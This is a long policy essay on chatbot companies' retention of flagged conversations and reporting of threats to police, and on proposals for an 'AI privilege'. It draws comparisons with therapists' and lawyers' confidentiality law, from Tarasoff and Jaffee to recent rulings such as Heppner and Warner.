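The obvious argument for keeping flagged logs longer is the Tumbler Ridge case, in which the attacker had a second ChatGPT account. If OpenAI had erased everything about the first account after 30 days, it would have had nothing to compare the second one with. A reviewer would also read a violent scene differently if she knew the company had already banned its author over several others.

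But OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her anyway, and keeping the old conversations for another five years would not have fixed that. To recognise a returning user, a company mainly needs a phone number, a payment card or a device identifier, which it can store separately from the conversations. Even these can point to the wrong person when a family shares a computer.

Old logs are also useful for appeals and audits. A user appealing a ban needs the company to have kept the messages it acted on. An auditor measuring how often reviewers misjudge people needs both the cases they dismissed and the cases they reported, though a sample without names would often be enough.

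Keeping flagged conversations for a long time mostly harms people who never hurt anyone. Someone who typed something frightening during a breakdown at 19 could still have a risk score at 26 under Anthropic's limit. Flagged conversations would also be an obvious target for blackmailers after a breach, and the longer a company keeps them, the more people a breach would expose.

Companies are trying different approaches to retention for their business customers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts to its most powerful models, and the replies, for 30 days on every platform, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. OpenAI is testing software that looks for patterns across interactions while the customer controls the stored text or the key to it. OpenAI's staff would learn only the type and severity of any risk the software found. That may be enough to close an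 account, but police who received such an alert would not know whom to protect.

For consumer chatbots, the case for long retention is strongest for the identifiers of users whom a human reviewer, not just a classifier, judged dangerous enough to ban. The case for keeping those users' conversations as long is weaker. Companies could strengthen it by publishing how often an old conversation has helped them stop a banned user who returned.

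## When may therapists and lawyers break confidentiality, and what has that done?

Long before chatbot companies did, therapists and lawyers had to decide what to do about clients who said they meant to kill someone. Both owe their clients confidentiality, and both may break it to save a life. Their rules also distinguish disclosing a danger to prevent it from testifying against the person who revealed it.

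### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a hospital of the University of California at Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then stopped the attempt to hospitalise Poddar and ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes. Poddar killed Tarasoff on 27 October.

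Her parents gave this account when they sued the therapists, the police and the university, saying that nobody had warned them or their daughter. A later commentary, *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, says that word did reach the family through the police. No trial resolved the point, because the parties settled after the Supreme Court of California allowed the claim against the therapists to go ahead in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

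The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Moore had told the police, but this did not defeat the parents' claim. The police had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. When a chatbot company reports a threat only to the police, the person in danger likewise depends on what the officers decide to do.

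Psychiatrists' organisations had objected that their members could not reliably predict violence and were wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction was difficult, but thought unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It reasoned that a warning, unlike confinement, does not deprive the patient of liberty. This argument is weaker for reports to the police, since one such report in Strasbourg led to an armed arrest.

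The judges wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," a sentence lawyers still quote, but they did not want therapists to report every threat. They recognised that patients carry out few of the threats they make in therapy, and said that a therapist should disclose a confidence only when this is necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly.

Justice Clark dissented, predicting that the ruling would cause more violence than it prevented. He expected some potentially violent people to avoid treatment, and others to come but hide the thoughts they most needed to discuss. Those who spoke openly might stop trusting a therapist who reported them, and their treatment would fail. He also expected therapists to protect themselves from lawsuits by warning people or hospitalising patients whenever in doubt. Since many patients make threats but few act on them, most of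 the harm would fall on people who were never going to hurt anyone.

Justice Mosk took a position between the two. He would have imposed a duty only on therapists who had actually predicted violence. He wrote that holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

### Duties and permissions

California's legislature later moved the law towards Mosk's view. It enacted section 43.92 of the Civil Code to limit therapists' liability, according to Justia's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*. Under the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a therapist is liable for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect someone from it only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".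 A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has fulfilled the duty.

In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that the duty can also arise when a patient's relative, rather than the patient, tells the therapist about the threat. But under section 43.92, a therapist is not liable if the patient rages about "them" without identifying anyone. OpenAI's current criteria for reporting users do not require a stated target, so they cover cases in which a California therapist would have no duty to act.

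California therapists also have a separate duty to tell the local police within 24 hours about a patient who makes such a threat, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* by CAMFT, the state's association of marriage and family therapists. The report triggers a temporary ban on the patient owning guns. The therapist must identify the patient but doesn't have to provide a transcript of the session. A rule like this can reduce the danger while revealing very little of what the patient said.

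Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose a duty on therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to disclose a threat, and four that have neither rule. In Texas, one of the 17, the supreme court refused in 1999 to impose a duty to warn because the state's confidentiality law allowed disclosure without requiring it. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act similarly allows chatbot companies to disclose conversations in an emergency but doesn't require them to.

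This variety in the rules confuses the people who apply them. In a survey by Pabian and colleagues, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. Many thought the law required them to warn people when it did not, so a legal duty may lead to more warnings than it requires. Their fear of liability may also be exaggerated. Soulier and colleagues examined 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006 and found that the courts ruled for the clinician in 46 and for the plaintiff in only six. They sent most of the others back to the trial courts.

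### *Jaffee v. Redmond*

A separate rule, called privilege, governs whether a court can make a therapist testify. The US Supreme Court addressed it in a case about a police shooting.

In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen. She said he had been about to stab another man, but his relatives said he was unarmed. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's family sued her and asked for the social worker's notes. When Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, the trial judge told jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the family $545,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

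In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to recognise a psychotherapist privilege in federal courts. The majority reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that even the possibility of disclosure could keep a patient from speaking freely. It also thought that courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege patients would not make many of the admissions that their opponents wanted to use.

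The majority refused to let judges weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because patients would then not know in advance whether their words would stay confidential. It also extended the privilege to licensed social workers, because they treat many people who cannot afford a psychiatrist.

In his dissent, Justice Scalia doubted that fear of a future lawsuit kept many people out of therapy, which had flourished before federal courts recognised any privilege. He also noted that people had always confided in relatives, friends and bartenders, none of whom had a privilege. His objection is relevant to proposals for an AI privilege, since people also confide in chatbots without one.

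### A warning without testimony

A footnote in *Jaffee* left open exactly when the privilege must give way. The Court did not doubt that it sometimes must, for example if a therapist can avert a serious threat of harm only by disclosing it. *Privilege in the Federal Courts* (2008), a column in a psychiatric journal, traces the long dispute over a "dangerous patient exception" back to this footnote.

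In 1998 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted such an exception in the case of a man who had told his therapist he wanted to shoot President Clinton. It allowed the therapist's testimony only if the threat was serious when the patient made it and disclosure was the only way to avert the harm. The Sixth Circuit rejected the exception two years later, in the case of a postal worker who had talked in therapy about killing his supervisor.

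The Ninth Circuit also rejected the dangerous-patient exception to psychotherapist-patient privilege, in *United States v. Chase* (2003). Steven Chase had threatened FBI agents during sessions with his psychiatrist, who told the authorities and later testified at his trial. The judges held that the privilege should have kept the testimony out. His conviction stood because it concerned a different threat, which he had made to a telephone operator at a clinic.

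The reasoning in these cases matters for chatbots. A warning is meant to stop an attack, but by the time of a trial the police have usually intervened and the defendant is often in custody. Testimony about what he said in therapy then helps to punish him and may do little to protect anyone. The warning therefore does not end the privilege, and a therapist can be free to call the police, or even have a duty to, and still be unable to testify against the patient.

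Prison can protect the victim too, and in some cases a prosecutor will have no witness to the threat except the therapist. But the police can still investigate what the therapist tells them and look for other evidence, such as a weapon or messages to the victim, and a court can consider hospitalising a patient who remains dangerous.

California's Evidence Code, by contrast, removes the privilege when a therapist reasonably believes that a patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. The same statement to a therapist in San Francisco may therefore have less protection in state court than in federal court.

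The Fifth Circuit reasoned differently in 2008. A patient made violent threats to his therapists after they had told him they would pass on any such threats. The court held that he could not have expected those statements to stay confidential, so no privilege covered them. Under that reasoning, telling chatbot users more clearly that staff may read their conversations and call the police weakens any later claim that they spoke in confidence, which is a problem for anyone who wants companies to be open about reporting.

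Chatbot users currently have no legal privilege. Cheon and colleagues recommend a separate control on punishment when conversations are referred, which would bring chatbots closer to the federal rule for therapy.

### The lawyer's rule

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most US states have adopted in some form, lets a lawyer reveal a client's information if the lawyer reasonably believes this is necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The harm need not be a crime or be caused by the client. It need not be imminent either, and the official comment gives the example of toxic waste in a town's water supply, which may not make people ill for years.

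The model rule lets lawyers stay silent, but a few states, including New Jersey and Illinois, require disclosure in some cases. California permits disclosure only to prevent a criminal act. If circumstances allow, the lawyer must first try to talk the client out of the crime and must tell the client that the lawyer can or will reveal it. No chatbot company promises its users anything comparable.

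The attorney-client privilege has its own exception for crime and fraud. A client who confesses to a past robbery keeps the privilege, but one who asks how to launder the money does not, because he is using the lawyer's advice to commit another crime. Telling a lawyer about a planned crime differs from asking for help with it.

A 1997 Massachusetts case shows how these rules work together. Joseph Tyree, a maintenance man who had lost his job and faced eviction, told his lawyer, Jeffrey Purcell, that he intended to burn down the apartment building. Purcell alerted the police, who found gasoline and bottles with wicks. Prosecutors then tried to make Purcell testify. The state's highest court agreed that he had been right to alert the police, but held that he did not have to testify unless Tyree had sought his advice to further the crime. The judges feared that lawyers would be reluctant to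 come forward if their warnings could be used to convict their clients, so in their view privilege can encourage warnings.

### A German contrast

German law gives professionals less choice when a life is at stake. Under section 138 of the Criminal Code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while there is still time to prevent it must tell the authorities or the person in danger. Anyone who fails to do so can face up to five years in prison. The duty also covers some other grave crimes, such as robbery. For most of these, section 139 excuses lawyers, doctors and psychotherapists who have seriously tried to dissuade the client or prevent the crime, but they must still give warning of a planned murder or manslaughter.

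Unlike the Californian duty, which depends on a therapist's special relationship with the patient, this duty also applies to ordinary citizens. It ends once the danger has passed, and the law on criminal procedure lets these professionals refuse to testify about what they learned in confidence. A psychotherapist in Cologne may therefore have to warn a patient's ex-partner and still be entitled to refuse to testify at the patient's trial.

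### Did duties to warn save lives?

The main test of Clark's prediction is a study of homicide rates by the economist Griffin Edwards, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). He collected data for every state and the District of Columbia from 1981 to 2003. States adopted their laws at different times, so he could compare the change in homicide rates in states that adopted a law with the change elsewhere. He adjusted for long-term trends in each state and for many other influences, including unemployment, police spending and signs of cocaine use.

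Edwards found that homicides rose by about 5% when a state made warnings mandatory. The published version of his paper, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), also put the increase at 5%, or 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people. Laws that only permitted warnings had no clear effect.

Two other results in the thesis support his explanation. Killings by someone other than a stranger rose by more, about 10 to 13%, as one would expect if the laws affected patients who threatened people they knew. The laws also had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery, which suggests that the rise in killings was not simply part of a general rise in crime.

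Still, there are good reasons to doubt that the laws caused the increase. Edwards had no data on patients, so he could not tell whether anyone avoided therapy or said less. The effect is also surprisingly large. He cites British research that attributes about 10% of homicides to people who had recently been in contact with mental health services. If the American share is similar, the additional killings caused by the laws would have to equal about half of all those committed by such people. That is possible if the laws kept many dangerous people out of treatment, but it is a lot to attribute to a rule that therapists seldom have reason to use.

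The timing of the laws is another problem, because many states passed them between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates in some cities much faster than in others. Edwards's measures of drug use were crude, as he acknowledged, and a steady trend for each state cannot account for a sudden epidemic. California's duty began before his data start, so the estimate depends on the states that adopted one later.

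Clark also found that killings by non-strangers fell by about 16% in four states whose courts had only indicated that they would probably impose a duty. Clark's theory does not explain why a probable duty would reduce killings when a definite one increased them. A table in the thesis meant to show that the laws did not affect manslaughter also repeats most of the homicide figures, apparently by mistake.

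The margins of error are also wide. With one way of dating the laws, the estimated effect of a mandatory duty on homicide ranges from roughly zero to a 12% increase. For permissive laws, it ranges from a decrease of about 10% to an increase of about 11%. Edwards recommends replacing duties with permissions, but his figures do not establish that permissive laws are safer. The figures are better evidence that mandatory warnings did not greatly reduce homicide than that they increased it. Some warnings may still have saved the people who received them.

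### What clinicians and patients report

Surveys of therapists give some support to Clark's fear that patients would say less. In a 1978 survey by Toni Pryor Wise, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. According to Edwards, *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan and Teitelbaum, 1993) found that 60% of therapists saw at least somewhat more reluctance to discuss sensitive information. He cautions that therapists may have overstated the harm because they disliked a rule that exposed them to lawsuits.

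Patients seem to have known less about the law than therapists feared. Daniel Shuman and Myron Weiner, who studied the psychotherapist privilege in Texas in the early 1980s, found that patients relied mainly on the therapist's ethics, rather than the law, to keep their secrets. A change in the law is therefore less likely to have a large effect, though their study was about privilege, not warnings. Surveys of patients also miss people who stayed away from therapy altogether.

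Therapists who discussed a warning with the patient before giving it reported that it had no effect on their relationship or even improved it, whereas warnings given without that discussion damaged the relationship. A chatbot company that secretly reports a user is taking the approach that worked worst in therapy, but telling a user who is about to attack someone could be dangerous.

### What a chatbot company lacks

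Therapists and lawyers need a licence that the state can take away. They know who their client is and can ask what he meant, see how he reacts and arrange another meeting, whereas a chatbot company's reviewer has only the account and its text. Lior adds that a therapist has a limited number of patients, while an AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, so even a low error rate could affect many of them.

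Therapists' training in assessing risk is a smaller advantage than it appears. In a 1997 survey, a third of trainee psychiatrists said they had received no training in assessing and managing a patient's risk of violence, and another third called theirs inadequate. Training may have improved since then. Unlike most therapists, a reviewer also has an exact record of everything the user typed, sometimes over many months.

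The professions' duty of loyalty is harder to replace. A lawyer must put the client's interests ahead of their own, and a therapist's first task is to help the patient. Chatbot companies have no such professional duty, and they must also consider lawsuits and bad publicity. Lior argues that their weaker duty of confidentiality makes it easier to justify requiring them to report threats. She is right that they would have fewer legal obligations to break, but Clark's objection that people would stop talking about their violent thoughts could apply whether or not the listener has a licence.

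Therapists also have a reason not to report too much. A therapist who breaks a confidence without justification can face a complaint to the licensing board, a lawsuit from the patient and the loss of their career. An American chatbot company that sends the police a harmless conversation in good faith risks little more than losing a customer.

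## Should conversations with AI be privileged, and would that stop a report?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks that people who confide in a chatbot should have the protection that patients and clients have. On 5 June 2025 he wrote on the social network X that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (quoted by the law professors Roth and Wexler in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, 2026). About three weeks earlier, a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, because the *New York Times* and other newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* (Ward, 2025) describes Altman's suggestion as a response to that order.

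In a podcast interview that July, Altman said that people, especially young people, used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He said the law protects what people tell a therapist, lawyer or doctor about the same problems, but "we haven't figured that out yet" for ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to produce the conversations in a lawsuit, according to *Sam Altman warns there's no legal confidentiality when using ChatGPT*.

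Altman (2025) made his fullest statement in September, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He asked for "the same level of protection" as for conversations with doctors and lawyers, and wrote that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. He also wanted exceptions, "like privilege in other categories". Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and people might review threats to someone's life or plans to harm others. The post mentions contacting the authorities only when a suicidal minor is in imminent danger and OpenAI cannot reach the parents. It does not mention referring adults' threats to the police, although OpenAI had announced the month before that it might do so when a threat was imminent.

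Altman did not make clear whether he wanted a privilege, which would keep conversations out of court, or a duty of confidentiality, which would limit what OpenAI itself could disclose. His complaints were about courts, but patients and clients have both protections.

### OpenAI's interest

A privilege would have given OpenAI a better reason to refuse the newspapers' demand for millions of chats. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, commented in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that companies "always prefer to have rules that shield them from liability". OpenAI's interest in a privilege does not make the proposal wrong, and in the newspapers' case users also wanted the chats withheld. But the interests of users and OpenAI differ when a user, or a user's victim, sues the company.

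OpenAI has also used its users' consent as a defence, asking a court in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit by arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This defence undermines any claim to privilege under current law, because someone who has agreed to disclosure can hardly claim to have spoken in confidence. OpenAI can reply that it was defending itself under the law as it stands while asking for a better one.

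By the spring of 2026 the focus of the debate had moved from lawsuits to violence. Newman (2026), in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*, says the Canadian shooting and the French raid spurred the debate.

### What the courts have decided

In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York fraud case, Judge Jed Rakoff issued the first ruling on whether chats with an AI are privileged. He denied protection to Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude, which were recorded in about 31 documents that FBI agents had seized when they searched Heppner's home. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, partly with information from his lawyers.

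Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing. Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to decide the point. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company collected what users typed, trained Claude on it and might disclose it to third parties even without a subpoena. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was less clear, but his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

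His point about confidentiality also matters for reports to the police. If a company reserves the right to disclose what users write, courts have a reason to find that those users never spoke in confidence. Roth and Wexler object that the law requires clients only to take reasonable steps to keep a secret, not to study the fine print of an online service.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT from disclosure. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026), in *Sohyon Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused the demand because it came too late and sought irrelevant material. He also held that the work product doctrine, which protects preparation for litigation, covered her use of ChatGPT.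 Because he had other grounds for refusing, the ruling carries less weight as a precedent than some commentary suggests.

Other civil courts have since sided with litigants. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case from March 2026, a magistrate judge reasoned that using an AI technically discloses information to a third party, but that an opponent is very unlikely to get it "absent some legal process to compel it" (quoted by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association). The law firm Jones Walker reports that in June a Texas business court protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations as work product, and a New York state judge, in *Assini v. Hayward*, quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. The New York judge declined to follow *Heppner* (Midpage, *AI on Trial in New York*) and pointed out that it was a criminal case (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*).

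Criminal defendants have had less success claiming privilege. In *United States v. Kim*, the securities fraud case, a Manhattan judge refused to quash a warrant for ChatGPT records. The defence had argued that the records would reveal "the substance of privileged communications" with counsel, according to Inner City Press (2026). Roth and Wexler explain that privilege does not prevent the government from seizing material under a valid warrant. But it can limit what investigators then read, and courts sometimes have a separate team or an outside lawyer remove the protected documents before investigators see the rest.

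### Why *Heppner* and *Warner* can both stand

Patti relied on work product protection and did not hold that ChatGPT was Warner's lawyer. Work product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A client usually loses that privilege by telling an outsider what he told his lawyer, but someone preparing for trial loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Typing the material into ChatGPT does not disclose it in either of these ways.

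Rakoff also rejected Heppner's work-product claim, but the facts differed from Warner's. Heppner had lawyers, and they had not asked for the documents. Warner was representing herself, so she did all the legal preparation on her side. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly protects material that a party prepares for trial. Heppner cited a similar rule for criminal cases, but Rakoff held that it did not apply, because it covers documents the government requests from a defendant before trial, and agents had seized these under a search warrant.

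The two results are therefore compatible, but parts of the reasoning conflict. Rakoff thinks the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, while Patti let a party without a lawyer claim it for her own. Rakoff treated Claude and Anthropic as third parties to whom Heppner had disclosed his secrets, while Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons". On work product, Roth and Wexler are more persuasive, since the civil rule names parties as well as lawyers, though they concede that Heppner might have lost anyway. No higher court has to resolve the difference until someone appeals. The case of a client who uses an AI at a lawyer's direction is also still open, as National Law Review notes.

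None of these rulings would help a user who writes about killing someone, because he is not preparing for a trial or a meeting with his lawyer. Roth and Wexler give the example of a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and writes the same in his diary the next night. The conversation with the lawyer is privileged, but police who find the diary can use it. On this view, the woman in Lee County who called her messages to Claude a diary would have no privilege. To protect her, a court or legislature would have to create a new one.

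### Gilman's general privilege

The historian Nils Gilman proposed an "AI interaction privilege" in a *New York Times* essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Chatbot confessions*. He began with Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom federal prosecutors accused of starting a small fire that later reignited as the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The complaint cited his conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which he said burning a Bible had felt "amazing". Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty.

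Gilman argues that many people turn to AI because they have no safe and affordable person to tell, and that chatbots draw them out as a good therapist does. If prosecutors can use these conversations as confessions, he argues, people will censor themselves and lose the benefit of confiding. The privilege he proposes would cover conversations in which the user seeks counsel or works through emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app's settings or claim the privilege later. He would protect the remark about the Bible but not Rinderknecht's question about whether someone is at fault for a fire started by a cigarette. He considers that question equivalent to an internet search.

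He would pair the privilege with a strict duty to report. The company would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believes that the user poses an immediate danger to himself or others "or has already caused harm". Courts could also get conversations in which someone used AI to plan or commit a crime.

Gilman's proposal would produce more reports than there are now, because American law currently lets companies stay silent about a threat, and OpenAI's stated policy is not to refer self-harm cases to the police, except for some involving minors. The proposal's wording on past harm also goes further than the therapist's duty he models the rule on, since therapists generally have no duty to report that a patient once hurt someone. The wording would require companies to turn in people who confess, even though he wants people to feel free to confess.

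### Swire's chatbot doctor

Swire would consider a privilege only in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. He told Quartz that this is a "very different proposal" from treating every chat like a psychiatric session. Conversations with doctors and lawyers have special protection because people need to speak honestly to them, and conversations with a chatbot in the same role could be protected for the same reason.

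This rule is easier to apply than Gilman's because the announcement shows which conversations are protected, so nobody has to decide years later whether a conversation about a divorce was emotional processing or a request for information. The rule would also leave most use of ChatGPT unprotected, which is reasonable. A study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, which Quartz cites, found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or social and emotional issues.

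But few of the people who confide in chatbots would benefit, because they mostly use general products whose makers avoid claiming to be anyone's doctor or lawyer. When prosecutors in *Heppner* asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer. Lawmakers also face some opposing pressure. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association urged Congress to prohibit AI from misrepresenting itself as a therapist. Lawmakers could reconcile such a ban with legal protection for conversations if a regulator first approved the product. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told Quartz that protection might extend to vetted systems that licensed professionals supervise.

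### Legal help for people without lawyers

Roth and Wexler want courts to apply the existing rules properly before anyone creates a new one. They start from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a case about an accountant employed by a law firm. Under *Kovel*, attorney-client privilege can cover a conversation with a non-lawyer who is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the lawyer's advice. The standard example is an interpreter, whom the client can bring. A client who uses a chatbot to organize a confused story for his lawyer might meet this test, but one who only wants a second opinion often would not.

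The test requires a lawyer to be involved, so for people without one, Roth and Wexler rely on the work product doctrine, as in *Warner*. They point out that some American public defenders have so many clients that they have refused new cases at the risk of punishment, and that some people accused of minor crimes face trial without a lawyer. Such a defendant may have to judge a plea offer, pick a jury and question witnesses by himself. If he plans this with a chatbot, the prosecution might read his strategy, which it could not do if a lawyer had typed the same prompts.

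Vyas (2026) raises the same concern in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, focusing on people who represent themselves in civil cases. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) share it in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, where they call Rakoff's ruling flawed because it threatens the legal help that AI can provide. The argument is persuasive within its limits. It rests on existing law, and anyone claiming protection has to prove it applies. But it doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT as a therapist, and their conversations are the most likely to contain a threat.

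### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the evidence. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies whose chatbots act like trusted advisers should owe users a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that binds lawyers, doctors and company directors. A fiduciary must disclose conflicts of interest and must not profit at the expense of the person who relies on it. A chatbot company under this duty could not sell what users tell it or keep a distressed user talking for its own commercial benefit.

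Erickson would let a company pass on what a user said only if the user agreed or in "extraordinary circumstances", such as a criminal investigation. That example is a poor fit for reporting, because a company that contacts the police on its own initiative may do so before any investigation exists, and many investigations concern crimes that endanger nobody. Read broadly, the exception would let a company hand over a conversation about shoplifting. A legislature that adopted the idea would need to specify danger to life.

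A duty of loyalty could still improve decisions about reporting. A company may report a doubtful case because it fears a lawsuit or a bad headline, and the duty would make those improper reasons. It could also require the company to consider gentler measures first. The user's interests cannot be the only ones that count, though, since they may conflict with those of the person he threatens.

Legislators are already regulating chatbot companies, whether or not they accept the term "loyalty". State lawmakers introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). A New Jersey bill based on EPIC's model would impose privacy safeguards on chatbots and let people sue the companies if the chatbots harm them. Rules like these can restrict what a company does with a conversation without keeping the conversation out of court.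 Federal judges can recognise a new privilege without legislation, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapists in 1996.

### Objections and replies

Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, argues that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship with a professional who owes duties and can face discipline. A chatbot has no professional licence that could be revoked. Daily Journal's *The illusion of the confidant* similarly argues that real confidence requires the listener to be accountable. Defenders of an AI privilege can answer that the law protects candour for the speaker's benefit, and that the speaker may need this protection just as much when the listener is a machine. That explains why users want protection, but not why the company should get the advantages of a professional without the burdens. This objection would be much weaker if legislators imposed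 duties of loyalty and confidentiality on the company.

The number of users is a harder problem. Rakoff cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use one AI platform every week, and they use it to write emails and plan holidays as well as to confide. A privilege covering all these conversations would keep out of court the kind of evidence that judges have always been able to see in diaries and letters. It would also invite what the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* calls "privilege laundering", in which people pass ordinary documents through a chatbot to put them out of reach. Narrowing the privilege and making users prove that a conversation qualifies would help, but Robbins doubts that courts could sort conversations by purpose at the scale of the internet.

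The Supreme Court expected the therapist's privilege to deprive courts of little evidence, because patients would otherwise keep quiet. But chatbot users already talk without a privilege, as Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025) points out in reply to Gilman. Justice Scalia made a similar point about therapy in *Jaffee*. Gilman could answer that many users do not know the law and will stop talking when they learn it. If they keep talking, a privilege would deprive courts of a great deal of evidence and make users only slightly more candid.

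A privilege could also protect the company from the people it has harmed. Suppose a user kills someone after months of violent messages, and the victim's family sues the company for ignoring them. The conversation is their main evidence. If it is privileged, normally only the user can permit its use, and he may be in prison or dead. The lawyer-client privilege survives the client's death, and an AI privilege modelled on it would too. The company could then use a secrecy rule it had asked for to keep the conversation out of court. Legislators could avoid this by giving the privilege to the user alone and removing it in lawsuits about the provider's own conduct. Such an exception would let a jury read the killer's messages, which seems a minor harm. It would be harder to accept if the newspapers suing OpenAI could use the same exception to obtain the conversations of millions of uninvolved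 users.

The International Center for Law & Economics adds that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the provider reads them for training or advertising. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. A credible privilege might therefore have to forbid providers from reading protected conversations, or require systems that make it technically impossible. That would satisfy the critics of OpenAI's business, but the company would also stop finding threats unless the law made an exception for safety checks.

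### One dangerous conversation under three rules

Suppose an American man tells ChatGPT on a Tuesday that he has bought a pistol and will shoot his brother, whom he names, at a family lunch on Sunday. In the same conversation he mentions that he once faked a burglary to claim on his insurance. OpenAI's software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it and believes him. The table shows what would follow under each of three rules if the law adopted only that rule.

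| Rule | Can OpenAI report the planned shooting? | Can OpenAI report the insurance fraud? | Can prosecutors use the conversation at trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege against testimony only | Yes | Yes, if other laws allow it | No |
| Duty of confidentiality with an exception for danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Absolute duty of confidentiality | No | No | Only from another source, such as his phone |

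A privilege against testimony would still let OpenAI call the police on Tuesday night, and officers could warn the brother and look for the pistol. The company could also report the fraud unless the Stored Communications Act stopped it, and a court might find that the man had consented when he accepted the privacy policy. At his trial, the privilege would keep prosecutors from reading his messages to the jury, but they could probably use whatever the police had found by following them up. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), a federal appeals court refused to exclude evidence on the ground that it derived from a defendant's privileged talks with her therapists. A case like the one in Lee County, where the messages are the alleged crime, would fail unless the privilege had an exception for threats. Under Gilman's version, the jury would hear about the planned shooting, because his privilege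 doesn't cover conversations used to plan a crime.

The duty of confidentiality with an exception does almost the reverse. It lets OpenAI report the shooting because a life is in danger, but makes it keep quiet about the insurance. This changes little for the threat, since the American emergency exception already permits that report. It would change cases without danger, provided the law did not let companies escape the duty through a clause in their terms. Once the police had the messages about the shooting, prosecutors could use them and get a warrant for the rest. Much would depend on how legislators defined danger. If the man had written only that someone in his family was going to pay, a rule requiring an imminent threat to an identifiable person would forbid the report, while a looser rule would allow it.

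Only the absolute duty would stop OpenAI from reporting the shooting. The company could close the man's account, and ChatGPT could urge him to get help, but nobody at the company could warn his brother. None of the proposals above includes such a duty. The nearest model is the Catholic seal of confession. German law exempts clergy from the duty to report planned murders they learn of in pastoral care, but a chatbot company cannot claim the religious freedom behind that exemption. In Europe, an absolute duty would also be hard to reconcile with *K.U. v. Finland*, in which the Court held that confidentiality online must sometimes yield to the protection of others.

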